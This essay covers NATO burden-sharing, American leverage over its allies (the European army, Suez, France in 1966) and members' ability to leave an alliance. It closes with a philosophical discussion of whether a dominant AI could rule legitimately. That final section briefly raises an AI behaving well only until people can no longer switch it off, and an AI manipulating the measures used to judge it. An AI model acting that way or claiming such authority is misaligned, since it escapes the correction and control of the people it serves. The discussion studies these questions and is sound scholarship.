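Large members of NATO spent a bigger share of their income on defence than small ones. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) showed that national self-interest was enough to explain this pattern, without assuming, as some Americans did, that the United States was more public-spirited than its allies.

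They started from the idea that defence against a common enemy is a public good. Forces that deter an attack on one ally also help deter attacks on the others, whoever pays for them. Their example has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose Big Atlantis is twice as large as Little Atlantis and values each division twice as much. Suppose also that each extra division is worth less than the one before and costs $90 million a year.

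| Division | Worth to Big Atlantis ($ million) | Worth to Little Atlantis ($ million) | Worth to both together ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| 2nd | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 3rd | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| 4th | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| 5th | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| 6th | 40 | 20 | 60 |

On its own, Big Atlantis would buy four divisions, because the fourth is worth more to it than the $90 million a division costs and the fifth is worth less. Little Atlantis would buy two. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis's four divisions protect both countries. A fifth would be worth only $40 million to Little Atlantis, so it buys none. Big Atlantis pays the whole $360 million, although Little Atlantis gets a third of the benefit.

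The alliance also ends up with too little defence by its members' own standards. A fifth division would cost $90 million and be worth $120 million to the two countries together, but neither would pay for it alone. If they split the cost of every division two to one, Big Atlantis would pay $60 million and Little Atlantis $30 million for the fifth, and both would want it.

The example is exaggerated, because a country that gets free protection may spend some of the money it saves on more defence. In the full model, the small ally usually contributes something, though less than its share. Olson and Zeckhauser also expected the pattern to disappear when countries are extremely frightened. Britain, for example, did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American strength grew. The steep rise in European defence spending after the invasion of South Korea fits this exception.

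Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on 14 NATO members in 1964, leaving out Iceland. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence, Britain 7 per cent, Belgium 3.7 per cent, Denmark 3.3 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean an exact match between the rankings. Portugal, the main exception, spent 7.7 per cent, largely because it was fighting to keep its African colonies.

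NATO's shared pipelines and depots provided another test of the model. The allies split the cost by fixed percentages, much like the two-to-one split in the example, so under the model the largest members should not have carried an unusually large share. The smaller members paid a larger share of their income than the big ones did. Most of the facilities were in Europe and eventually belonged to their host countries, which also helps to explain why small members were willing to pay.

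This is suggestive, but the sample is only 14 countries. The United States had forces all over the world in 1964, and it would have spent heavily on them even if Denmark had doubled its army. A correlation between size and spending also cannot show that small allies spent less because the United States spent more. To test that, one would have to check whether they cut their budgets when American spending rose. The pattern weakened after the late 1960s, when NATO began to rely more on conventional forces and each ally's army mattered more to its own defence.

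The small allies probably saved less money than the gap between 9 and 3.3 per cent suggests, since Denmark would never have spent like a superpower. Neutral Sweden spent roughly 4 per cent, though its location gave it some free protection too. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that a country sheltered by an ally's territory may get much of the benefit of an alliance without joining, which describes Ireland even better than Sweden.

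Before the treaty, Washington could get its way on Article 5 because the Europeans feared it would not sign. Olson and Zeckhauser argued that the large ally loses its best threat once the treaty is signed, because abandoning a small ally to a common enemy would hurt the large one as well. But they added that allies can make policy concessions instead of contributing money. A government that contributes few soldiers may have to go along with decisions it dislikes, a concession that does not appear in any defence budget.

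Olson and Zeckhauser refused to say that the small countries should pay more, because no one can work out what is fair from a model of self-interest. They cited a thesis by Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou, who had applied British income tax rates to whole countries. By that standard, the United States was paying about the right amount, the larger European members too much, and the small ones too little.

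### Protection from Germany

The alliance gave France protection from Germany as well as from the Soviet Union. France had fought Germany three times since 1870, and in 1950 the Americans were asking it to accept German rearmament. A West German army strong enough to hold back the Soviets without American help would also have been strong enough to frighten France. Building such an army might have frightened the Soviets into attacking before it was ready, and Germany's neighbours would have been caught in that war.

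With American troops in Europe, a smaller and less independent German army was enough. The French National Assembly rejected Pleven's European army in August 1954, but within months the allies agreed to bring West Germany into NATO on other terms. Adenauer promised that his country would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and German combat forces would serve under allied command. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent, a commitment its military chiefs had refused to consider in early 1948.

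The Germans also benefited, because their neighbours became more willing to let them recover. Following a French proposal of 1950, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The occupation ended in May 1955. European politicians deserve much of the credit for the common authority, and a divided and defeated Germany was a smaller threat than the Germany of 1914 or 1939. But trusting Germany would have been a much greater risk for French governments if they had expected the Americans to leave.

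### What the weaker states gave up

Rearmament was the most visible cost. Under American pressure after the invasion of South Korea, Attlee's government raised its planned defence spending for the next three years to £4.7 billion. In 1951 it helped to pay for this by charging National Health Service patients for false teeth and spectacles. Aneurin Bevan, who had founded the service, resigned from the cabinet in protest. British industry could not produce weapons on that scale, and Winston Churchill's government slowed the programme after taking office that October.

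American bases brought money and jobs, but they also made the places around them targets. American bombers arrived in Britain in the summer of 1948, during the Berlin blockade, without a treaty that Parliament had approved. The two governments later agreed that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" in light of the circumstances at the time. This seemed to give Britain a veto, but nobody could know whether there would be time for a joint decision once a war had begun.

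Greenland suffered more than most. In 1951, when it was still a Danish colony, Denmark signed an agreement that let the United States build bases there. Two years later the Danish authorities gave Inughuit families near the base at Thule a few days to leave so that the base could expand. Denmark's public policy was to keep nuclear weapons off its soil in peacetime, but in 1957 its prime minister, H. C. Hansen, secretly let the United States know that he would not object to them in Greenland. In 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule. Danish voters did not learn what Hansen had done until 1995.

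The protection itself frightened West Germans. NATO planned to make up for its shortage of soldiers with nuclear weapons, many of which would have exploded in Germany. In June 1955 the allies rehearsed such a war in an air exercise called Carte Blanche. The German press reported that the 335 simulated bombs would have killed 1.7 million Germans and injured 3.5 million more, not counting the effects of fallout. An invasion would have been terrible too, but the alliance had made its members' safety depend on a nuclear threat, and if that threat failed to prevent a war, the war might destroy them.

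Governments also lost some of their freedom in foreign policy. In December 1948 the Dutch army attacked the Indonesian republic, which had declared independence from the Netherlands. The United States suspended Marshall aid for the Dutch administration in the Indies and warned the Dutch government the following spring that Congress might not pay for weapons for the Netherlands itself. The Netherlands recognised Indonesia's independence in December 1949. American pressure was not the only reason, because Indonesian resistance had already made the war very expensive. The Dutch government saw the outcome as a loss, although most Indonesians benefited from it.

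Britain kept some freedom to depart from American policy. It recognised the Communist government of China in January 1950, although the United States refused to, and suffered no serious penalty. Governments had less freedom when they needed American money or weapons for the policy in question. Relying on the United States also gave Western Europeans less reason to build the forces and industries they would have needed to manage without it, so independence became more expensive the longer American protection lasted. Their later reliance on American technology raises the same problem.

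### Benefit without agreement

Most Western European states probably gained more than they gave up. They recovered quickly, avoided another war with Germany and spent less on defence than they would have needed to spend on their own for the same protection. They would have achieved some of this without the Americans, and the value of American protection depends on how likely a Soviet attack was. But the drawbacks were mostly moderate, except for the nuclear risk, which might have outweighed everything else if deterrence had failed.

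The Americans paid for much of Europe's recovery and let the Europeans discriminate against American goods, which helps to answer the complaint that Washington drove an extortionate bargain. In the *Port Caledonia* case, by contrast, the master of a tug demanded £1,000 for help that the court later valued at £200. The Americans also expected to benefit, but a bargain can be fair when both sides gain from it.

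It is much less helpful on consent. Simmons's objection to treating benefits as agreement applies to railways as well as to clean streets. Winegrowers around Carmagnola who had voted for the Popular Front in 1948 could use the second track as easily as those who had voted for De Gasperi. They had good reason to be glad of it, but using it did not mean they agreed to Italy's place in the alliance.

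The record of whole countries also supports the distinction between gaining from American leadership and consenting to it. Of the three economies that Lundestad compared, West Germany's gained the most ground on the United States, but its people had the least say in the arrangements of the late 1940s. Britain's economy lost ground, although its government had been among the freest to choose.

Benefits can still lead to real consent later. When West Germans voted in 1953, they had seen several years of growth under the arrangement and could compare it with what the Social Democrats offered. Their votes counted as agreement because they could have chosen the Social Democrats instead.

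## Influence and exit after joining

West Germans approved Adenauer's alliance policy in 1953, but later Germans might want something different. Consent can lapse as circumstances and opinions change, so it matters what a government could do if it came to regret joining. The economist Albert Hirschman, writing in 1970 about firms and other organisations, called the two options voice and exit. Voice is the ability to change the stronger party's decisions from inside. Exit is the ability to leave, which counts for little if the stronger party punishes those who go or forces them back. Hirschman saw that leaders listen more carefully to members who might leave.

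### Ikenberry on institutions

In *After Victory* (2000), the American political scientist John Ikenberry describes three courses open to a state that has just won a great war and is suddenly much stronger than the others. It can dominate the weaker states, abandon them, or try to use its advantage to build an order they will accept. The weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. To reassure them, a state that chooses the third course joins institutions that restrain it as well as them. It gives up some short-term gains, and in return the others commit themselves to an order that suits it and may last after it has lost its lead. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which the losers of an election can accept defeat because the winners' power is limited.

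Ikenberry's *Power and liberal order* (2005) explains how the allies could influence American policy. Because American government is open and decentralised, foreign governments can lobby several parts of it and usually anticipate its decisions. Ikenberry calls these openings "voice opportunities". NATO and the economic institutions added regular consultation, which made American power more predictable.

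The openness did not always help the allies. It let European ambassadors argue with the State Department, but it also let Vandenberg weaken Article 5. Ikenberry notes that the United States tried to bind other states while keeping its own hands as free as possible, and that the institutions made it increasingly difficult for any alternative order to replace them. He counts this difficulty as a reason for their stability, but it also weakens the case for treating stability as evidence of consent, since members may stay because they like the arrangement or because they no longer have an alternative.

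Disputes in which Washington badly wanted something that its allies did not are a better test of his argument than ordinary consultation.

### American plans for a united Europe

American officials wanted Western Europe to unite. In the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State*, John Foster Dulles, who became secretary of state in 1953, said that American policy since 1946 had assumed it would.

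The permanent organisation that Clayton had demanded in Paris began work in April 1948 as the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC). The Americans wanted it to have a strong executive under a well-known politician, preferably the Belgian Paul-Henri Spaak. The British wanted governments to keep control, and they largely succeeded, because the OEEC's decisions generally required every member's agreement. In October 1949 Paul Hoffman, the head of the ECA, urged the OEEC's council to create a single large market. The ministers agreed to remove more import quotas but set up nothing like the authority he had in mind. The search for a strong leader ended in 1950, when the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, became a part-time "political conciliator".

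The Americans could not get what they wanted even though these governments relied partly on American money. Milward regarded this as a major American failure. Western Europe did begin to integrate in 1950, but through the French plan for coal and steel, which covered only six countries and did not include Britain. Washington supported the plan.

But the demand was easy to resist. The Americans could not simply impose a union, because one made up of unwilling governments would have been useless to them. They were also unsure what they wanted. *Allies and Other Strangers*, an article published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, observes that neither Americans nor Europeans knew how an integrated Europe would fit into an Atlantic partnership.

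### The French parliament and the European army

The Americans had a much clearer aim in 1953. They wanted West German soldiers and planned to get them through the European Defence Community (EDC), the treaty that grew out of Pleven's proposal for a European army. Six governments had signed it in May 1952, but the French parliament had not voted on it.

On 14 December 1953 Dulles told the North Atlantic Council in Paris that if the European army were not created, the United States would have to make "an agonizing reappraisal" of its basic policy in Europe. Time's *Western Europe Strong Words* took this to mean that American troops might leave the continent. The Press' *France and E.D.C* (1953), an editorial in a New Zealand newspaper, described French resentment as bordering on hysteria, even among politicians who supported the treaty. The editorial sided with Dulles on the grounds that the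 army was almost wholly a French idea. But Pleven had proposed it under American pressure to accept German soldiers.

On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to set the treaty aside without further debate. Almost a hundred of the 319 were Communists, and the motion would have failed without them. The party had lost its cabinet posts in 1947, but its deputies could still help defeat the most important American proposal in Europe.

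Dulles called the vote a "saddening event" and blamed nationalism "abetted by Communism". He promised to review American policy, because Congress had attached conditions to its military aid for Europe, but he warned against abrupt or ill-considered action, and the American divisions stayed. In March 1955 President Eisenhower endorsed the replacement arrangement in the White House's *Statement by the President of United States Policy* (1955). The arrangement relied on the Western European Union, an enlarged version of the Brussels Treaty group, to control the level of armaments.

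Dulles had implied that there was no good alternative to the EDC, but his own department had been looking for one since the autumn of 1952. One option, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, was to bring West Germany straight into NATO, which eventually happened. The threat to withdraw was also hard to believe because, as Olson and Zeckhauser later argued, abandoning France would have hurt the United States as well.

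French deputies therefore had the power to refuse, but they could not stop German rearmament. On 24 December 1954 they voted against the new arrangement by 280 to 259. The British government made clear that West Germany would rearm anyway, and six days later the deputies approved the arrangement by 287 to 260. Many deputies who had opposed the European army because they feared German soldiers ended up with a German national army instead, although it came with limits on German weapons and a promise of British troops.

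### Suez

In 1956 the United States forced Britain, its closest ally, to abandon a war. After Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal on 26 July, Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed to attack. Israel invaded the Sinai on 29 October, and British and French forces joined two days later.

Britain's weak point was the pound. The Bank of England had promised to keep it at $2.80, so when people sold pounds, the Bank had to buy them with its dollars. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains that the Bank tried never to let its reserves fall below $2 billion, because it thought the markets would take a lower figure as a sign that the pound was about to fall. The reserves had been falling slowly, but after the invasion people sold pounds much faster.

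The chancellor, Harold Macmillan, had expected help from Washington or, failing that, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Britain had helped to found the IMF and was almost entitled to borrow a modest amount from it. But a loan large enough to save the pound depended on American support. The US treasury secretary, George Humphrey, refused that support until Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations", which had called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of foreign troops.

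Britain stopped fighting on 6 November. Macmillan thought this would be enough, but the Americans also wanted the troops out of Egypt. On 4 December he would have to announce that the reserves had fallen below $2 billion. With no other source of money, the cabinet agreed to withdraw all its troops by 22 December. Macmillan's representatives saw Humphrey on 3 December. He first repeated that the United States could not support a very large IMF loan, which he had earlier said might cause a run on the Fund. Then he offered to support $1.3 billion, of which Britain could draw $561 million at once. The speed of this change suggests that Humphrey had never been very worried about the Fund.

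Most other governments also wanted the Suez invasion to stop, and Britain could hardly complain that nobody had consulted it when it had hidden its own plans from Washington. American pressure also helped Egypt, the weaker party in the war. Still, the British cabinet had considered the canal a vital interest, and the American treasury secretary made it give way. Suez is an exception to Dobson and Marsh's observation that Washington could not decide outcomes in Western Europe through economic aid.

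Suez also fits poorly with Ikenberry's account, which lists the IMF among the institutions that restrained American power. In this case, membership gave the Americans more leverage over Britain, because they had so much influence over who could borrow.

France had taken part in the same invasion, but Boughton notes that the franc was not convertible, so speculation against it mattered little. France stopped mainly because Britain did. French leaders became more convinced that they could not rely on their allies, and their work on nuclear weapons sped up. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960.

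### Leaving under the treaty

Article 13 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* allows any member to leave one year after giving notice to the American government, but only once the treaty has been in force for twenty years. The treaty came into force on 24 August 1949, so no member could have left under this article before August 1970. Article 12 gave any member the weaker right, after ten years, to ask the others to review the treaty with it.

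Western Europe was at its weakest during those twenty years, and a government that regretted joining in 1955 had no right under the treaty to leave. The French had originally wanted a fifty-year treaty and mainly feared that the Americans would leave, so the restriction was not an American trick. Still, the treaty by itself did not meet the condition that consent must be open to withdrawal. Whether members could leave in practice depended on what the United States would do if one of them tried.

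### France in 1966

De Gaulle came closest to trying. Raflik, in *Political consultations on defence matters after France's withdrawal*, describes his decision as the end of a long series of French attempts to reform the alliance. Bidault had proposed a High Atlantic Council in 1950, and de Gaulle sent his own proposals to Washington and London in 1958. In March 1966 his foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, wrote that negotiating changes would be pointless because France's partners all preferred things as they were, or wanted even more of what France disliked. The other Europeans, as well as the Americans, were therefore responsible for the failure of France's attempts at reform.

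On 7 March, in *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson*, de Gaulle announced that France would take its forces out of the allied commands and recover full control over its territory and airspace. France would still fight beside its allies if one of them suffered an unprovoked attack, and it would remain a party to the treaty, so he did not need to invoke Article 13. The French government gave the nearly 30,000 allied soldiers stationed in France until 1 April 1967 to leave.

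ADST's *France Has DeGaulle to Withdraw from NATO* (2014) collects interviews in which American diplomats recall the French withdrawal. John Leddy, who ran European affairs at the State Department, said that nobody considered keeping troops in France against de Gaulle's wishes. But Acheson, back as an adviser, wanted to retaliate in every possible way. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's former national security adviser, pointed out that this amounted to throwing France out of the alliance and that the president would want to think very carefully first. George Vest, then a junior official, told Acheson that most European governments would refuse to join in. Vest remembered the policy that followed as cold and uncooperative in some areas but not vindictive.

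Leddy also recalled Johnson rewriting an angry draft into "the sweetest reply", but Johnson's first short answer, on the evening of 7 March, was less friendly. It said that the French action raised "grave questions" about how the alliance's responsibilities and benefits fitted together. These men were describing their own government's restraint many years later, and they had reason to make it look good. But the troops did leave, and the American headquarters moved overnight from its camp near Paris to Stuttgart, a couple of weeks before the deadline.

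France lost little by leaving NATO's integrated command. It kept the treaty's protection, and about 60,000 French soldiers stayed in West Germany under an agreement with Bonn. In August 1967 the French chief of staff and NATO's supreme commander agreed on how those forces could fight under allied control in a war, if the French president approved. France rejoined the integrated command in 2009.

France had unusual advantages. West Germany lay between it and the Soviet army, so American troops there still protected France after American forces left French soil. France also had its own nuclear weapons. The allies needed its airspace to fly between Germany and the Mediterranean, because Switzerland and Austria were neutral. A West German chancellor who asked the Americans to leave would have had none of these advantages.

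Iceland, which had no army, also asked American troops to leave, after its parliament voted for this in March 1956. The government dropped the request in November, when the Soviet invasion of Hungary had made the danger look greater and American loans were on offer. The Americans had not refused to leave, but Icelanders had fewer ways to manage without them than the French did ten years later.

### Hungary in 1956

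Hungary had no right to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956, because the pact's members had committed in 1955 to stay for twenty years. NATO's members had made a similar commitment. The two alliances differed in how the Soviet Union and the United States behaved.

After an uprising in Budapest in late October 1956, the Soviet leaders first offered to discuss withdrawing their troops from Hungary, but on 31 October they decided to invade. The next day the Soviet ambassador, Andropov, told Moscow that Imre Nagy's government was leaving the Warsaw Pact and would ask the United Nations to guarantee Hungary's neutrality if Soviet troops kept arriving (*Andropov Report, 1 November 1956*). The main attack began on 4 November. It killed about 2,500 Hungarians, and some 200,000 fled the country.

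This order of events complicates Lieber's comparison between Budapest and Paris. The Hungarians announced their exit after Moscow had decided to use force, partly because they could see the troops coming. Soviet leaders were also reacting to the return of other political parties and the collapse of Communist authority. De Gaulle never declared France neutral, so nobody knows how Washington would have treated an ally that did.

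Moscow sometimes gave way. It withdrew its troops from Romania in 1958 after Romanian leaders asked, and it let Albania leave the pact in 1968. But Romania was firmly Communist and had Soviet allies on most sides, while Soviet troops could not have reached Albania by land without crossing Yugoslavia or Greece. Lieber's contrast still largely holds, because the United States never invaded a NATO ally to keep it in the alliance or to replace its government.

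### Athens and its allies

Athens shows that an invited leader can start doing so. Thucydides describes this in the first book of his history of the war between Athens and Sparta. After the Greeks drove back the Persian invasion in 479 BC, a Spartan general commanded their joint fleet. The Greeks of the Aegean found him violent and overbearing, so they asked the Athenians to lead them instead. They formed an alliance, which historians call the Delian League because its treasury was on Delos. The members were independent and made decisions at common meetings. Athens determined which cities would contribute ships and which would pay money.

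Around 470 BC the island of Naxos tried to leave the Delian League. The Athenians besieged it and forced it back in. Thucydides calls it the first allied city to lose its freedom contrary to the established rules, and adds that the same later happened to the others. When Thasos rebelled a few years afterwards, Athens took away its ships and made it tear down its walls.

Thucydides partly blames the allies for their own weakness. Most of them disliked serving far from home and chose to pay money instead of supplying ships. Each payment probably seemed sensible at the time, but Athens used the money to enlarge its own navy, so a city that rebelled had neither the ships nor the experience to resist.

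Earlier in the same book, in a speech set decades after the revolt of Naxos, Athenian envoys defend their empire to the Spartans. They say the allies asked them to lead, so they did not take the empire by force. Fear, honour and self-interest then made them keep it, they say, and by the time many allies hated them, it no longer seemed safe to let go. Thucydides composed the speech himself, so it may not be what the envoys said. Their argument is an early form of Lundestad's thesis, and they use the original invitation to excuse an empire that the allies wanted to leave.

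NATO's smaller members also relied on a stronger ally for much of their defense, as Olson and Zeckhauser's figures suggest. Two differences from Athens made American restraint easier. Athens lost income whenever a city left, whereas the United States was spending money on its allies and could save some of it by withdrawing. The NATO allies also kept their own armies, and Britain and France had their own nuclear weapons.

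The fate of Naxos still matters for judging a treaty like NATO's. Even a clearly written right to leave would have done little for cities that had given up their ships. Such a right loses value, without any change to the treaty, as a member comes to depend on the leader for things it used to do itself.

### Greenland and dependence in 2026

In January 2026 President Donald Trump was pressing an American claim to Greenland, a self-governing territory of America's ally Denmark, even though Article 1 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges members to settle their disputes peacefully. Besch and Varma (2026), in *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?*, attribute his retreat at Davos later that month to a fall in the markets, weak support among Americans, and the European Union's threat to use its new anti-coercion instrument, a law that lets it retaliate against economic pressure. Europeans still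 had some influence, but mainly by threatening to make the policy expensive rather than through consultation inside NATO. Besch and Varma concede that a demand with real support in the United States would be a harder test.

Besch and Varma think Europe has no realistic exit for now. About 70,000 American troops remain, and European forces rely on the United States for early warning, missile defence and much of their command system. They expect Europe to close a substantial part of this gap by 2030, though some of the most advanced capabilities will take a decade or more. Meanwhile, the more immediate threat is that the United States will leave, as it was in Dulles's speech. *How Europe Fights Russia Without the U.S.* (Bateman and Besch, 2026) reports that in July Trump was again threatening to pull troops out. The European Union had already accepted a lopsided trade deal in 2025, partly to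 keep American protection. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO unilaterally, but the Carnegie Endowment's *No, A Democratic Congress Won't Save Europe* (2026) points out that he can still undermine the alliance through what he says and does. It expects no return to the old relationship after the Democrats' victory in the November elections.

Technology may become a stronger source of American leverage than troops. American companies hold about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud computing market and supply most of its advanced chips and artificial intelligence. Besch and Varma note that Washington could in principle interrupt these services, though doing so would badly damage American firms in their largest foreign market. *Europe's Trump Cards* (Sigl-Glöckner, Inan and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic, because the United States also depends on Europe for uranium enrichment, turbines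 and customers. This dependence might deter an American threat, but it would not make leaving easier. *Europe Is Stuck With America* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) argues that economic and technological dependence will be far harder to reduce than military dependence, partly because governments would have to persuade private companies to change suppliers. A European government could leave NATO a year after giving notice, but its hospitals, banks and ministries might still be using American software.

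## Whether a more capable mind could rule by consent

European ministers often disliked what American officials wanted after 1945, but they understood it. Monnet could even persuade Clayton that a customs union should wait. The United States had far more money and weapons than its allies, but its officials were no cleverer than theirs. A dominant AI is an AI system, or a group acting as a single system, that people could no longer overrule by force or by withholding cooperation. People living with one might be both weaker than it and unable to follow its thinking. Some philosophers' arguments imply that such an AI could never have rightful authority, however well it governed, while others allow that it might.

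### Authority as a service

The best case for the AI comes from the Oxford legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about human governments. He restated his theory, the "service conception" of authority, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). By authority he means a right to rule, which gives other people a duty to obey.

Raz sets two conditions for legitimate authority. People must do better at what they already have reason to do if they try to follow the authority's instructions than if they don't, and getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. One of his examples is the law on medicines. Most people want to avoid poisoning themselves or others, and the experts behind the law know more about dangerous drugs than they do. If the law served the drug companies instead, it might have no authority. But patients may need to decide for themselves whether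 to undergo a treatment.

Authority in this sense is stronger than advice, because a legitimate authority's orders can bind people even when the orders are mistaken. A driver who thinks a speed limit is foolish may campaign against it but has to obey it in the meantime.

Neither condition requires the authority to be human or elected. Raz did not think democracy was the only legitimate form of government, and he compared following an authority to relying on an alarm clock or a speed limiter. Suppose an AI forecasts floods below a dam and orders farmers to move their animals, and far fewer animals drown than when engineers gave the orders. The farmers don't need to understand its forecasts. They already had reason to save their animals, and judging by the record, obeying the AI helps them do so.

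This would not make the AI a general ruler. Raz limits authority to matters where both conditions hold, so being good at predicting floods would not give the AI authority over schools. He also thought that people are not fully themselves if agents, machines or superiors make too many of their decisions.

Raz says an authority exists only if people can also find out, with reasonable effort, that the conditions hold. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) doubts that people can often know this. She argues that good results justify acting as if an authority were legitimate, but not believing that it is. Raz could reply that meeting his conditions is most of what legitimacy means. Her point about vagueness is harder to answer. Farmers agree that drowned cattle are bad, but citizens disagree about what would count as governing a country better, so they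 may be unable to tell whether an AI has done it.

Track records are also poor evidence about rare disasters. If an AI had a one-in-twenty chance of making a catastrophic decision each year, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. And an AI would have earned most of its record before it became dominant, when people could still switch it off. A system with other aims would have had good reason to behave well then.

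### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), the American philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what governments should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor usually knows more about an illness than the patient does, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

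Estlund asks whether people could accept a ruler's claim to know better. He does not conclude that every government needs actual consent, since hardly any would have it. If one religion were true, its priests might know best how everyone should live, but a doctrine that atheists reasonably doubt still could not justify forcing them to obey. Only reasonable points of view count, so the objections of someone who wants to subordinate another race have no weight.

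The economist Bryan Caplan challenged Estlund on this in a 2006 debate on the website Cato Unbound. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, he wrote that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund had replied in *On Bosses* that his question was not rhetorical and that some bosses are legitimate. He thinks democracy has some ability to find good answers, as a jury does, and that reasonable people can agree on this even when they disagree about who the experts are.

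Caplan's point is stronger when applied to an AI than to the human experts Estlund had in mind. Reasonable people can doubt that economists know best, but it might become unreasonable to doubt that an AI forecasts floods better than anyone else. Estlund's objection would then lose much of its force on floods, but it would still apply to how to weigh farmers' losses against the cost of a higher dam, or what children should learn about religion, because a record of accurate forecasts settles very little about such questions.

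*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports Jason Brennan's reply to Estlund. Brennan agrees that expertise alone doesn't justify power over others. He argues instead that incompetent voters should not have such power. Even if he is right, his argument for taking power away from some people doesn't justify giving it to a machine.

Estlund's own theory might justify an AI's authority even over people who never consented to it. He holds that if refusing consent to an authority would be morally wrong, people are under that authority whether or not anyone asked them. He calls this normative consent, and it resembles Pitkin's view that people ought to obey a government that deserves their consent. If an AI could prevent a plague that no human government could stop, refusing to let it give orders might well be wrong.

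But an AI could usually help without ruling. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, asks why respecting experts should mean obeying them rather than listening carefully or honoring them in other ways. If the AI published its advice on the plague, an elected government could turn the advice into law, and the law would also get everyone to act together. It would be wrong to ignore the advice, but not obviously wrong to leave the final decision with the government. The AI would have a better claim to command in an emergency that moved too fast for any human to approve its orders.

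### Equal treatment and public reasons

Thomas Christiano, another political philosopher, bases democratic authority on equality. Rost (2026) writes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Christiano thinks institutions must treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise, so a ruler who secretly gave everyone's interests equal weight would not meet this requirement.

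People could check some of this without understanding how an AI thinks. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula is secret, but journalists found large racial disparities in its predictions by comparing them with what defendants later did. Farmers could similarly compare how often the flood AI sacrificed rich and poor villages. It would be much harder to check a decision with no obvious comparison, such as a plan that made one region poorer for thirty years to prevent a war.

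Who decides also matters, because citizens who vote can see that each has one vote, whatever they think of the result. If an AI ruled, they would have to infer from its decisions that they are equals.

The liberal philosopher John Rawls similarly held that governments should use power only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, and should justify it with reasons that citizens can follow. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even correct automated decisions look arbitrary to people if the system can't give reasons they understand.

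This demand is plausible if it means that citizens must understand what a policy is for and why officials think it will work. It can't mean that every citizen must follow every calculation, or no government could set a safe level of lead in drinking water. An AI could state its aims plainly. It might have more trouble explaining why it expects a policy to work if its real reasons involved thousands of interacting causes and its simple explanation was only a story that people would find convincing.

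### The comparability argument

Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, published his paper in April 2026. His central claim is that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", which he defines as a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern. Nobody had to state the assumption because it had always been true.

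To test whether a more capable mind could rule by consent, Rost imagines an AI that far exceeds every person and human institution in most of the abilities governing requires. He gives it a modest job, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must periodically renew it. He also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so if the arrangement fails even on these terms, the cause is the gap in ability rather than bad intentions.

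He then applies six tests: whether the AI's authority is legitimate, whether anyone can hold it to account, whether people can correct it or shut it down, whether they can contest its power, whether it stays within its job, and whether the wider system could survive its failure. He finds deep problems with four of these. Better design might solve two of them, since independent courts could police the limits of the AI's job and several AIs could check one another. But he thinks the other two, legitimacy and people's ability to contest power, need new political theory. The remaining tests, accountability and shutdown, depend more on technical progress, though he has doubts about accountability.

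The theories of legitimacy he considers do not all fail in the same way.

| Theory | What it asks of a ruler | Rost's finding if the gap is extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Public reason (Rawls) | Reasons that reasonable citizens can follow and accept | Fails, because citizens cannot assess the reasons |
| Discourse theory (Jürgen Habermas) | Laws that grow out of discussion among free and equal citizens | Fails, because the AI is not part of that discussion |
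| Public equality (Christiano) | Equal treatment that people can recognise | People may be unable to tell |
| Non-domination (Philip Pettit) | No power to interfere that citizens cannot control | Fails, even if the AI is benevolent |
| Service conception (Raz) | Better results for those who obey, which they can check | The most promising route, but harder as the gap grows |
| Results alone | Just outcomes | Needs a way to judge outcomes without relying on the AI |
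| Fiduciary theory | Acting in people's interests, with their power to end the arrangement | Fits best in principle, but people may be unable to judge or dismiss the AI |

The first finding depends on the difference between opaque and incomprehensible reasoning. An AI's reasoning is opaque if researchers lack the tools to inspect it, which better tools might fix. It is incomprehensible if people could inspect every step and still not follow it. Rost expects a very capable AI's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because an AI that used only reasoning people could follow would lose the advantage that made it worth appointing.

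An answer is often much easier to check than to find. Someone who could not find the way out of a large maze can still follow a marked route and see that it works. An AI might therefore discover policies that no human would have thought of and still make an honest case for them that humans could test. Humans would find it harder to test the case for policies whose merits depend on forecasts decades ahead.

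Rost's objection to Raz is stronger. A powerful AI would change the world it acted on, so people could not easily tell what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate how they planned to measure its success and influence those measures. People might then need the AI's own abilities to check whether the measures still captured what they cared about.

His most useful point is that several safeguards would fail together if people could no longer understand an extremely capable AI's performance. They would need that understanding to judge its explanations, question it usefully and know when to punish it. When a central bank explains itself badly, by contrast, legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint another.

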